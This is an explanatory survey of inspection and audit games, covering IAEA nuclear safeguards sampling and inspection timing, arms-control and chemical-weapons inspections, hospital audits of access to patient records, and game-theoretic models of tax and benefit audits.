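IAEA inspectors need to know how much missing material matters, how soon they have to find it and how many containers to check. The IAEA measures the amount in significant quantities, each roughly enough that someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive from it, allowing for losses in processing. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary sets one significant quantity at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For uranium below 20%, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

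The time allowed for detection depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb components. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA set timeliness goals of one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for material that needs further processing, such as low enriched uranium. It allowed more time in states where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material. The 2022 edition still ties the frequency of inspections to timeliness goals, but also lets planners work from the time a particular state would need for each step towards a bomb.

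Even the one-month goal can be too slow. The IAEA estimates in both editions that converting plutonium metal into bomb components takes 7 to 10 days if the facilities are ready and tested. A state that diverted metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the components almost three weeks before the next inspection.

### How many items to check

Suppose a store holds 100 sealed containers with 1.6 kg of plutonium in each. To obtain 8 kg, a state has to empty at least five of them and disguise the loss. If the inspector checks n of the N containers at random, a particular falsified container escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all d falsified containers escape with probability of about (1 − n/N)ᵈ. Setting this equal to β, the chance of missing the diversion altogether, gives the IAEA's formula:

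n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up.

With N = 100, d = 5 and β = 0.1, β^(1/5) is about 0.631, so the formula gives 36.9 containers, which rounds up to 37. The formula is slightly cautious because it ignores the fact that an inspector never draws the same container twice. With 37 checks, the exact chance of missing all five is 63/100 × 62/99 × 61/98 × 60/97 × 59/96, or 9.3%.

The IAEA commonly uses detection levels of 20%, 50% and 90%. The table gives the number of containers to check out of 100.

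| Falsified containers | 20% (low) | 50% (medium) | 90% (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| **5** | 5 | 13 | 37 |
| **50** | 1 | 2 | 5 |

A state could also take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 50 containers. Five random checks would then very probably include a falsified container, but detecting a 10% shortfall takes a more precise measurement than detecting an empty container. The IAEA therefore divides its sample between quick methods that reveal large losses and slower methods that reveal small losses. If an instrument detects an emptied container only 80% of the time, checking 37 containers has about an 83% chance of detecting the loss of five, compared with 90% with a perfect instrument.

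The sample size also depends heavily on the significant quantity. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from NPEC, a Washington research group on nuclear proliferation, argues for cutting the significant quantities by a factor of about eight. For plutonium that would mean 1 kg, which a state could take from a single container in the example. The inspector would then have to check 90 containers instead of 37 for the same 90% chance of detection.

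### Visits that a plant cannot predict

Selecting containers at random does not help if the operator has time to refill them before the inspector arrives. The standard safeguards agreement for non-nuclear-weapon states requires at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. But it lets the IAEA make some routine inspections without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling".

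At plants that make reactor fuel, the IAEA inspects on random dates with short notice. The operator sends regular reports, often daily, to a secure electronic mailbox, listing the material it has received, processed and shipped. It has to file each report before it knows whether an inspector will come. When an inspector arrives, they check the plant against the reports already in the mailbox. If the operator could wait to file until it knew an inspector was on the way, it could report accurately for inspection days and falsely for all others.

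According to the IAEA, short-notice random inspections give 100% coverage of transfers of nuclear material between plants within a state. This presumably means that any transfer may be checked, since inspectors who come on random days cannot see them all. The inspections also make it harder for a plant to hide a shortage by borrowing material from another plant. Without them, the IAEA has to inspect several plants at about the same time to rule out borrowing. Its glossary allows short-notice random inspections to replace these simultaneous visits at fuel fabrication plants.

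At centrifuge plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, inspectors can make a limited number of short-notice visits to the centrifuge halls. They look for signs that the plant has diverted uranium or enriched it beyond the declared level. The visits follow arrangements that protect the design of the centrifuges.

The value of a random visit depends on how long the evidence lasts. If misuse of a plant leaves traces for 30 days, four visits on independent random dates in a year have about a 29% chance of finding them. If the traces last only a week, the chance falls to about 7%. If the operator gets a week's notice and can remove the traces in that time, the chance is zero.

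### Fewer interim inspections

The IAEA verifies a plant's whole stock once a year and makes interim inspections in between to detect diversions sooner. Avenhaus calculated how much one interim inspection helps deter a violator who gains more the longer the violation goes undetected, assuming the annual stocktaking is certain to reveal the loss. Without an interim inspection, deterrence requires a penalty at least as large as the gain from a full year's violation. One interim inspection halves the required penalty if it detects every violation. If it misses half of all violations, the required penalty is two-thirds of the year's gain, and false alarms raise it slightly.

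Under integrated safeguards, the IAEA can replace some regularly scheduled interim inspections with fewer inspections on random dates. It can do this only in states where it has drawn the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can accept a lower chance of early detection there because a state that diverted spent fuel would also need a hidden plant to extract the plutonium. According to Hiroshima for Peace, 69 non-nuclear-weapon states were under integrated safeguards at the end of 2021.

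Suppose a state has ten similar reactors that would otherwise each get three interim inspections a year, or 30 in all. If the IAEA instead picks two reactors at random on each of the three occasions, it makes six visits a year, and each reactor has a 20% chance of a visit each time. That chance meets the deterrence threshold in the running example, where the penalty is four times the gain. It would not deter a state whose gain and penalty were equal.

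Published totals suggest how thinly the IAEA spreads its inspectors. NEI Magazine reports that in 2023 they carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, and spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field. That is an average of just over two activities per location, and the count of days includes travel and rest. IAEA (2025) gives similar totals of inspections and facilities for 2024. These figures don't separate random visits from scheduled ones, so they cannot show how much effort random dates have saved.

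The IAEA did not always meet its own goals under the older, more uniform system either. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, cites the agency's results for 276 facilities that held plutonium, highly enriched uranium or similar material in 2000. The agency fully met its goal for the amount of material in 88% of cases and its timeliness goals at 85% of facilities. The IAEA acknowledges that safeguards funding has not kept pace with demand.

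### Quotas and challenge inspections

Safeguards agreements limit how many person-days the IAEA can spend on routine inspections, where a person-day gives one inspector access to a facility for up to eight hours. A reactor can receive at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year. For a plant with L kilograms of plutonium, the limit is 30√L person-days or 450, whichever is larger, so a plant with 900 kg can receive 900. Under the square-root formula, quadrupling the plutonium doubles the limit. Very small facilities receive at most one routine inspection a year.

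The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow capped the number of visits rather than the number of days. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. New START, which limited long-range weapons, allowed 18 a year, up to 10 at bases with deployed weapons and the rest at other sites.

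Each side could count how many visits the other had left in its annual quota, and Dresher's model predicts violations once the quota runs out. However, extra missiles hidden at a base in December would probably still be there in January, when a new quota began. Annual quotas are therefore better suited to lasting violations than to ones that a state can complete in a few days.

New START inspectors also made surprise checks during announced visits. They gave notice that they were coming to the country but named the base only after they arrived. At a missile base, the hosts then stated how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to examine. As with the mailbox at a fuel plant, the hosts had to commit to their figures before they knew which figure the inspectors would check. But a quota gives no assurance if the visits stop. Inspections stopped in March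 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in early 2026.

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines routine inspections of declared sites with challenge inspections. A member state that suspects another of secretly making or storing chemical weapons can request an inspection at any site on that state's territory, declared or not. The inspected state has no right to refuse, though the convention's executive council can block the request by a three-quarters majority. No state had made such a request by 2020, and Greengarden (2020) describes one as "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

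Governments decide whether to request a challenge inspection. A government that makes a challenge risks a diplomatic quarrel and retaliation, and perhaps embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, while every other member shares the benefit. In the basic game, this means the inspection cost c is high for the challenging government. The threat of a challenge may still deter some violations, but a state that has seen no challenge in decades has reason to think the inspection probability is close to zero. Random selection would avoid this problem, because inspecting a state would not imply that anyone had accused it.

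After Bashar al-Assad fell in late 2024, Syria's new authorities let inspectors visit places that his government had not declared. The OPCW, which enforces the convention, had visited 20 locations since March 2025 and judged that Syria might have to declare at least two of them (OPCW, 2026). Inspectors then found dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other munitions, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The new government helped them, and they did not use a challenge inspection.

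### How far game theory guides the IAEA

Supporters of game theory can cite the sampling formula, which assumes an opponent who falsifies as few items as possible to obtain a significant quantity. Random selection keeps that opponent from knowing which items inspectors won't check. Supporters can also cite the IAEA's stated aim of deterring diversion.

But the formula takes β as given, whereas in the game it would follow from the inspectee's gain g and penalty F. The IAEA also sets the false alarm probability by convention, generally at a small value such as 1%, to limit how many discrepancies it has to investigate. Avenhaus calls the model of Munich's ticket checks operational, because it gives concrete advice on how often to check, but he calls his own arms control model only conceptual, because it offers insight into the problem.

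The critics' most basic objection is that nobody knows the payoffs. The IAEA describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects deterrence to be stronger when it is better able to detect violations. When it analyses how a state could acquire material for a bomb, it deliberately does not judge whether the state intends to do so. The agency depends on its members' cooperation, so it could hardly publish an estimate of how much each of them wants a bomb.

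A high detection probability partly answers this objection. If false alarms are negligible, a 90% chance of detection deters any state whose gain is less than nine times its penalty, so the inspector does not need precise values for either. The IAEA can raise the chance of detection, but governments decide what happens to a state that is caught. If a state expects its allies to block any sanctions, the penalty F may be close to zero, and even a 90% chance of detection might not deter it.

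Critics also doubt that the inspector can carry out its random policy. States can reject individual inspectors, and they can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial or military secrets. Under the additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, visits to further locations usually require 24 hours' notice, though this can be two hours or less if inspectors are already at the site for another purpose. An unannounced visit may not surprise anyone if the inspectors need visas and flights. The IAEA considers these limits when it plans inspections, including whether short-notice random inspections are practical in a given state. The inspection probability in the model therefore depends partly on negotiation with the inspectee.

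### Sites that nobody declared

Sampling declared containers cannot reveal an undeclared plant. If all 100 containers in the store are intact and the state makes plutonium elsewhere, the inspector can check every one and still have no chance of detecting the violation.

In the early 1990s the IAEA discovered undeclared material and activities in states that had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. It responded with reforms that led to the model additional protocol in 1997. States that adopt the protocol declare more of their nuclear industry, such as research and the manufacture of equipment. Inspectors can visit more places and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. The protocol forbids the IAEA to check the extra information "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors choose locations selectively or to resolve a particular question. Finding a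 hidden site depends more on intelligence and noticing inconsistencies than on random selection.

The IAEA reported in 2025 that inspectors using this kind of access in 2019 and 2020 had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran. The particles were evidence of undeclared material, but the inspectors had to know where to look before they could find them.

The IAEA's annual conclusions reflect the same gap. For 2024, it drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states with safeguards agreements in force, according to IAEA (2025). It no longer draws conclusions for states that keep the original version of a protocol meant for countries with little nuclear material, because that version limits what the agency can verify. For 61 states, it was still assessing whether they had undeclared material, according to a reprint of the agency's statement in Energy Jobline (2025).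 For another 31, which had no additional protocol in force, it could draw a conclusion only about declared material.

Inspectors can lose access even to declared sites, as happened at most of Iran's nuclear facilities after the military attacks of June 2025. By November, the IAEA had resumed inspections at many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). It stopped all field verification in February 2026 because of renewed conflict, and by June it had carried out one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant, but none at Iran's other declared facilities (IAEA, 2026). In an earlier report, the agency warned that the longer it could not verify Iran's declared stocks, the greater the risk that it could no longer give assurances about them (IAEA, 2025).

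## Auditing access to sensitive data

Hospitals give staff broad access to patient records because treatment cannot wait for somebody to approve each request. Some employees use that access to look up a neighbour, a colleague or a celebrity, so hospitals look for misuse afterwards. The record system logs every time an employee opens a patient's file, but nobody has time to check all the entries. Software raises an alert when an access looks suspicious, for instance because the employee and the patient share a surname, and privacy officers investigate some of the alerts.

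Most alerts come from ordinary work. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports about 1.8 million accesses and more than 30,000 alerts on a typical workday at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, far more alerts than the privacy officers could investigate.

### Choosing the punishment as well as the audits

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital auditor who can check one of n targets, such as accesses to patients' records. As in other inspector leadership models, the auditor first commits to a probability of checking each target, but here the auditor also commits to a penalty F for any violation found. The employee knows this policy and picks the most profitable target.

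Unlike in the earlier examples of leadership, heavy penalties here also hurt the hospital. They can make the workplace fearful and less productive, and the hospital has to replace people it suspends. The model therefore subtracts kF from the hospital's utility, whether or not the hospital catches anybody.

Suppose an employee would gain 4 from opening a celebrity's record undetected and 1 from opening a colleague's. The deterrence threshold for each record is g/(g + F), as in the basic game. The table shows how often the hospital has to check each record to deter both violations. The last column adds the cost of the audits, at 5 each, to the cost of the penalty, with k = 0.5.

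| Penalty F | Celebrity's record | Colleague's record | Audits needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 1.30 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 50% | 20% | 0.70 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 25% | 8% | 0.33 | 7.6 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 4 nearly halves the number of audits the hospital needs. If the penalty goes much above 4, the downside of the extra severity outweighs the benefit of needing fewer audits.

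### Why the best penalty is hard to find

The employee's expected payoff from a target is g − p(g + F). If F is fixed, this payoff is linear in the audit probability p, and a computer can find the best probabilities quickly by solving one linear program for each target. Each program finds the best policy under which that target is the employee's best choice, and the auditor uses the best of these policies. If the auditor chooses both p and F, the product of the two makes the problem non-convex. A policy halfway between two allowed policies may not be allowed, and a search can stop at a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

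This can happen even with two records. Suppose the hospital has one audit. It loses 10 if the employee opens the celebrity's record undetected and 2 if the audit catches it, while the losses for the colleague's record are 3 and 1. With no penalty, the hospital's best strategy is to steer the employee towards the colleague's record, for an expected loss of 2.6. A penalty of 1 raises the total to 2.9, because the penalty itself adds more to the hospital's loss than it prevents, and a penalty just below 2 raises it to 3.3. At a penalty of 2, a single audit is enough to deter both violations, and the loss drops to 1. A hospital that tried slightly higher penalties and stopped when its losses grew would conclude that it should have no penalty.

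The hospital could instead try many closely spaced penalties and keep the best, but the more a penalty costs, the closer the spacing must be. Blocki and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that, under the best policy, the auditor either ignores a target or checks it just often enough to make it no more attractive than the one the employee chooses. The ignored targets are the ones worth least to the employee, so the algorithm sorts the targets by value and tries each possible cut-off. For each cut-off, the problem reduces to finding the roots of a polynomial in F. The algorithm can get as close to the best policy as the auditor likes, and its running time grows only polynomially with the number of targets.

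Real organizations have more than one auditor, and not every auditor can check every record. A manager may have authority only over her own staff, and a financial auditor may not be able to judge a privacy violation. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) adds such restrictions. For example, if only two auditors can check a group of three records, the three audit probabilities cannot add up to more than 2. The algorithm works with these limits and assigns auditors to specific records only at the end. With 200 targets and 100 auditors, this cut the computing time from 234 minutes to 81. The test used random payoffs, so it measures only speed, not whether the policies would deter anyone.

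The same paper lets the penalty vary by target. The best penalty for the target the employee will choose is then zero, because a penalty there would push the employee towards a target where a violation does more harm. A zero penalty only makes sense for a violation the auditor has decided to tolerate, and a hospital would have trouble explaining it to the patient.

### Which alerts to check first

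A privacy office handles alerts by type, and the number of each type changes from day to day. In the model of Yan and colleagues, the auditor sets a cap on the time spent on each type, so that a common type doesn't use up the whole day. The auditor then draws the order in which to check the types at random from a set of orders with chosen probabilities, so an employee cannot tell which types the auditor will reach.

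Seven types have 5,040 possible orders, and each order allows many combinations of caps. Finding the best policy is computationally hard even when the order is fixed. Yan and colleagues therefore start with generous caps and shrink them as long as the result improves, adding useful orders one at a time. In a small artificial case where they could compute the optimum, this method came within about 1% of it while examining about 2.5% of the possible caps.

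Yan and colleagues then tested the method on 28 workdays of Vanderbilt's access logs from 2017. The alerts covered cases where the employee and the patient shared a surname, department or address, or lived within half a mile of each other. Including combinations of these, there were seven types of alert. Together they produced only about 420 alerts a day, so the experiment covered a small part of the hospital's workload. The researchers picked 50 employees and 50 patients at random from those involved in alerts, and assumed that any of the employees might open any of the patients' records.

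The game-theoretic policy did better than three simpler ones. The first went through the alert types in random order, the second used random caps, and the third started with the most serious type and finished it before moving on. Random order came close when the auditor could check only 20 alerts a day. Once the auditor could check 90 a day, less than a quarter of the average daily number, the calculated loss fell to zero because no employee gained from a violation. The ranking was similar on a public set of 1,000 credit applications.

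Investigating the most serious alerts first tended to work very badly. The four most serious types produced about 91 alerts on an average day. An auditor with time for 90 would usually have no time left for other types, so an employee who knew this could safely look up a neighbour or someone in the same department.

### Warning the user

Employees usually learn of an audit only afterwards, if at all. In *To Warn or Not to Warn*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019) consider a system that can respond immediately to a suspicious request for a record. It shows the employee a warning that the access may be investigated and asks whether to proceed. The auditor checks some of the accesses at the end of the day.

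Warnings help when the auditor has too little time to deter violations. In the running example, suppose the auditor can check only one suspicious access in ten, half the rate needed for deterrence. The employee violates every time, and the hospital loses 9.2 on average. Now suppose the system shows a warning at random half the time, and the auditor checks only accesses with a warning. An employee who sees a warning has a one in five chance of being checked and gives up, while one who sees no warning knows the access won't be checked and goes ahead. The average loss falls to 5 with the same number of audits.

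An employee might keep requesting access until no warning appears. Yan and colleagues point out that a request withdrawn after a warning stays in the log, so they set aside 1% or 5% of the audit budget for employees who request access again after withdrawing.

The greater difficulty is that warnings can also deter honest staff. In three months of Vanderbilt's logs, users who received a warning withdrew 18.6% of the time. The model counts each honest withdrawal as a loss, and if that loss is large enough, the best policy is to show no warnings.

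The experiment used 56 workdays of logs from 2017, with about 10.75 million accesses and 26,000 alerts. For each of 15 test days, the system estimated the coming alerts from 41 earlier days. One baseline set the audit probabilities at the end of the day, as in ordinary auditing, and another updated them after every alert without giving warnings. The two baselines performed about equally, so updating alone did not help. The table shows how much adding warnings to the second baseline improved the auditor's expected payoff, for different losses from an honest user's withdrawal and with 1% of the budget set aside.

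| Alerts the auditor can check per day | Withdrawal costs 1 | Withdrawal costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **30** | 16% | 7% |
| **50** | 47% | 36% |
| **70** | 77% | 69% |

The smallest gain in any setting was about 3%, with 30 audits, a withdrawal cost of 10 and 5% of the budget set aside.

These gains depend heavily on how much is lost when an honest employee withdraws a request. The experiment set this loss at no more than 10 and the loss from a missed violation at 400 to 2,000, based on an expert's advice. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a perfect measure of the loss from an honest withdrawal. The most common type of alert, for an employee and a patient with the same surname, occurred about 197 times a day. If a dishonest employee preferred this type, then by the paper's formula, warnings at the start of the day would stop being worthwhile once the loss from an honest withdrawal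 exceeded about 11. The true loss could be much higher if a doctor gave up on a record and then treated the patient without it.

### What the models assume about insiders

Both experiments use real hospital logs but hypothetical violations. The researchers worked out what a rational employee would do under each policy and calculated the auditor's payoff from that. Neither experiment measured whether actual snooping fell.

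Both assume that the employee knows the policy. Blocki and colleagues defend this as good security practice, since an audit should still work if its method becomes public. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for such games in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*. They concede that insiders rarely see the whole policy, but argue that a policy that withstands a partial leak will probably also withstand an opponent who knows less.

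That argument works for employees whose motives match the model's assumptions, but it is weaker for those who act on impulse or have unusual motives. The best policy in *Audit Games* may never check the records worth least to a typical employee, so an employee with a private grudge could open such a record without risk. Even a modest error in the assumed values can stop the policy from deterring violations. With a penalty of 2 in the two-record example, the hospital checks the colleague's record a third of the time. If the employee valued that record at 2 instead of 1, they would gain 0.67 on average by opening it.

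These values are harder to estimate than the number of alerts, which a hospital can count. Yan and colleagues call the payoffs in their 2018 experiment ad hoc and say they don't know how sensitive the results are to these payoffs. They also treat the game as zero-sum, so whatever an employee spends on a violation counts as a benefit to the hospital.

The alerts also miss some improper accesses. An employee who looks up a former partner with another surname, living across town, triggers none of the four rules, so the auditor would not see that access however the alerts were ordered. A hospital could check a few accesses that triggered no alert, but with more than a million accesses a day, it would rarely pick the right one.

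### Policies that learn

Machine learning can remove some of the restrictions on the auditor's policy, such as having to follow a fixed list of priorities. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) train a neural network for each side to find that side's best reply to the other. The method adds each new reply to the existing ones, recalculates how each side should mix them, and repeats. The attacker still chooses the best attack and knows more than before, including the current state of the detection system. Tong and colleagues tested the method on fraud and intrusion detection and found the resulting policies robust.

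Another approach learns from one round to the next. Researchers judge such a method by its regret, the difference between its total payoff and that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. The idea had reached privacy auditing by 2011, when *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* cited work by Blocki and others on "regret minimizing audits".

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives a result of this kind for people who report their own circumstances to obtain a benefit. The auditor doesn't know how many people are in each category, and the numbers may change every round. Total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the guaranteed limit on average regret halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The method also protects the auditor if people settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor. It requires known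 payments and penalties, and people who respond rationally to published audit rates. A hospital would also have the problem that it never learns about most of the violations it misses.

In 2026, Kim and colleagues, who are interested in auditing AI training data, listed much the same difficulties as open problems. They ask how to estimate payoffs from noisy data, how to randomize audits that insiders can partly observe, and what an auditor can guarantee against a weaker, more realistic attacker.

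### Use in practice

None of these papers describes a hospital or firm using a game-theoretic policy to audit access to data. In 2013, Blocki and colleagues hoped that work with security researchers would quickly lead to applications, because similar models already guided physical security. Kim and colleagues cite the use of such models for checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport and for scheduling US air marshals, but no comparable use in data auditing.

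In 2018, Vanderbilt University Medical Center announced a "break-the-glass" policy for the records of celebrities and other public figures. An employee who tries to open one of these records sees a pop-up warning with a request to justify the access. The employee can still open the record, but knows that an auditor may check the access. According to Yan and colleagues, the hospital did not optimize when to warn or when to audit.

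## Auditing tax returns and public spending

A taxpayer files a return before the tax authority decides whether to audit it, so the authority can base the probability of an audit on the reported income. But the taxpayer knows this and can choose a report less likely to lead to an audit.

### Evasion as a gamble

The first well-known model of tax evasion (Allingham and Sandmo, 1972) leaves out this possibility. *Tax Compliance* (Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein, 1998) describes it as a gamble. The taxpayer chooses how much income to report, every report has the same chance of being audited, and an audit always reveals the true income.

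Suppose the taxpayer earns 100, the tax rate is 30%, and a caught evader pays the missing tax plus a penalty of the same amount. Evading 1 in tax then gains 1 without an audit and loses 1 with one, so the deterrence threshold g/(g + F) is one half. Below that threshold, a taxpayer who cares only about the average result reports nothing. A cautious taxpayer evades less, but still evades some tax. With logarithmic utility, a common way to model caution, the taxpayer evades 14 of the 30 in tax if the audit probability is 0.4, 7 if it is 0.45, and none if it is 0.5.

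Raising the tax rate to 40% reduces evasion in this example. At an audit probability of 0.4, the taxpayer evades 12 in tax instead of 14, because the higher tax leaves less income to risk. This result depends on the penalty being proportional to the evaded tax. If the penalty is proportional to the hidden income, as in the original model, a higher tax rate could increase or reduce evasion.

Modeling evasion as a gamble predicts far more of it than occurs. Andreoni and colleagues report that US civil penalties were typically 20% of the underpaid tax, or 75% for fraud, which would put the deterrence threshold at an audit probability of 83% or 57%. In 1995 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited only 1.7% of individual returns. Yet when it intensively audited a set of 1988 returns, it found that 53% of households had paid the correct amount and 7% had paid too much.

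### Auditing only the low reports

If the authority can commit to a policy in advance, it does better to concentrate on low reports. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, compared purely random audits with a cutoff rule, under which the authority audits every report below a certain income and no others. They found that the cutoff rule is always at least as good for the authority. In the version Andreoni and colleagues describe, the authority audits reports below the cutoff at random, just often enough to deter evasion.

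For example, suppose 100 taxpayers have incomes of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, with ten people at each level. The tax rate is 30%, the penalty again equals the evaded tax, and taxpayers care only about the average result. Nobody can plausibly report less than 10. The table compares four policies. Its revenue figures include penalties and do not subtract the cost of audits.

| Policy | Average number of audits | Revenue |
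|---|---|---|
| **Audit 15% of all returns** | 15 | 705 |
| **Audit half of reports below 40** | 15 | 1,020 |
| **Audit half of reports below 100** | 45 | 1,650 |
| **Audit half of all returns** | 50 | 1,650 |

Under the first policy, everybody reports 10. Under the second, the 30 people who earn less than 40 report honestly because they face the threshold probability of one half. Everybody else reports 40 and is safe. The third policy makes everybody honest with fewer audits than the fourth, because nobody would falsely report earning 100.

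The rule taxes the rich lightly. Someone who earns 100 and reports 40 pays 12, the same as someone who earns 40. Andreoni and colleagues point out that this applies only among taxpayers whom the authority cannot otherwise tell apart. If the authority sets separate cutoffs for, say, surgeons and shop assistants, the tax system as a whole can still take a larger share from people with higher incomes.

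The rule also directs every audit at someone who has told the truth, while 60 of the 70 people who report 40 are lying. Once the returns are filed, auditing a low report brings in nothing, while auditing a report of 40 would bring in 18 on average. An auditor paid according to the evasion uncovered would therefore audit reports of 40 instead of low reports. If taxpayers expected that, those with high incomes would have a reason to report less than 40.

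A related scheme, by Kim Border and Joel Sobel, would pay a rebate to taxpayers whose audits show they told the truth. In Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 account of this research, Border doubts that lawmakers would reward people for doing what they ought to do anyway, or that it would be fair to reward only the honest people who happen to be audited.

Italy has used an audit cutoff for small firms and self-employed people. Under its Sector Studies, they entered their details into official software, which calculated the revenue the tax authority presumed they had. Those who reported at least that much were exempt from audits under the scheme, though they could still face other audits. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, studied more than 26 million of these files from 2007 to 2016 and found that many taxpayers reported almost exactly the presumed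 amount.

Disclosing the cutoff raised reported revenues by an estimated 6.3% to 7.7% compared with keeping it secret. This estimate depends on a model, since nobody observed the same firms under a secret cutoff. Better evidence comes from a reform that Italy introduced sector by sector from 2011. It widened the gap in audit risk between the two sides of the cutoff. As the theory predicts, firms that had been above the cutoff tended to report less relative to it, and those below tended to report more. Overall, reported profits in the affected sectors rose by an average of 16.2% over six years.

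In principle, disclosure could also reduce compliance, because some people would learn that they are at greater risk than they thought and others that they are safe. Tan and Yim (2011) designed a laboratory experiment to test this possibility. They note that tax authorities are often reluctant to disclose such details. The IRS, for example, publishes the audit rate for each income class but resists demands to explain what makes an audit more likely.

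### Some evasion must remain

Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, drop the assumption that the IRS can commit to an audit rule. They argue that an announced rule is not credible, because the IRS would want to depart from it once it had the returns. In their model, taxpayers have either a high or a low income, and the IRS decides which reports to audit after receiving them. It tries to maximize the taxes and fines it collects, minus the cost of the audits.

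The IRS never audits a report of high income, since nobody would make one falsely. It audits a report of low income only if enough of those reports are false to cover the cost. Let h be the share of taxpayers with high incomes and s the share who would cheat if it paid, while the rest are honest by habit. If a false report saves g in tax, the fine is F and an audit costs c, the probability q that a would-be cheat with a high income files a false report is

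q = (1 − h)c/[sh(g + F − c)].

Suppose half of 1,000 taxpayers have high incomes and half of those would cheat, with g = 10, F = 10 and c = 4. Then q is one half, so 125 of the 250 would-be cheats falsely report low incomes. Another 500 people report low incomes honestly, so one low report in five is false. An audit brings in 20 if the report is false and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4, which just covers its cost. If taxpayers care only about the average result, the IRS audits half of the low reports, because that probability leaves would-be cheats indifferent between cheating and reporting honestly. If there were less evasion, audits would lose money and the IRS would stop making them.

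Doubling the fine to 20 cuts the number of false reports to about 77 and the audit probability to one third. The penalty paradox does not apply, because the IRS tries to maximize its revenue, which includes fines.

The number of false reports in this model stays at 125 as long as there are at least that many potential cheats. If everyone with a high income were willing to cheat, q would fall to a quarter and the number of false reports would not change. Campaigns for honesty would therefore achieve nothing until fewer than 125 potential cheats remained, when the IRS would stop auditing and all of them would cheat. Graetz and colleagues warn against basing policy on this result, partly because it can fail when the IRS has a limited budget.

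If incomes can take any value, the model has an equilibrium in which everybody hides the same amount of income. With a tax rate of 30%, a penalty equal to the evaded tax and an audit cost of 3, that amount is 5. The authority can then work out everyone's true income by adding 5 to the report, but it still has to audit them to collect the evaded tax. Each audit recovers 1.5 in tax and 1.5 in penalties, which equals the cost of the audit.

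The IRS falls between the two models. It automatically compares returns with the income that employers and banks report, which is close to a commitment, since anyone who understates a salary can expect a query. But it selects many other audits using a secret score for how likely each return is to contain errors, and taxpayers cannot hold it to that rule because they cannot see it.

### When many people lie at once

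A limited budget creates another problem, because each person's chance of an audit then depends on what everyone else reports. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit, with half entitled to 1 and half to 2. A person who falsely claims the higher amount loses 4 if audited, so lying is profitable only when the chance of an audit is below one quarter. The agency can afford 150 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim the higher amount and each has a 30% chance of an audit, so nobody wants to lie. If everyone claims the higher amount, the chance falls to 15% and lying is profitable. Both situations are equilibria, and the agency cannot be sure which will occur.

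*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, by Das and colleagues, therefore judges an audit policy by the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor. For the example above, their results imply that no policy can rule out everyone lying unless the agency can carry out more than 250 audits. An agency that budgets by assuming that most claims will be honest could be badly wrong.

If the agency can make as many audits as it is willing to pay for, it can commit to an audit rate instead of a total number. Das and colleagues give an example with the same payments and penalty in which no audit rate is the best one. At exactly 25%, people entitled to the lower amount are indifferent between lying and being honest. In the worst equilibrium they all lie, and the agency's payoff is 0.25 per person. Just above 25% they are honest and the payoff is close to 1.875, but a rate slightly closer to 25% would always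 be slightly better. The agency has to assume that indifferent people will lie, whereas Maschler's inspector could rely on an indifferent inspectee to comply.

In more general cases, people whose true entitlement is below some level all claim the amount that is most profitable to claim falsely, and everyone else is honest. An auditor can also set the audit rates after seeing all the claims. This is no better than fixing the rates in advance when audits are limited only by their cost and penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments.

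### Letters that threaten an audit

Several tax authorities have tested whether taxpayers respond to the threat of an audit. In 1995 Minnesota sent letters to 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers, telling them it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian (2001), in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, compared these taxpayers with a control group that received no letter. Low- and middle-income taxpayers who received the letter increased their payments from the year before. The effect was much stronger among people with more opportunity to evade, such as farmers and the self-employed. It was not statistically significant among people who had no farm or self-employment income and did not pay estimated tax.

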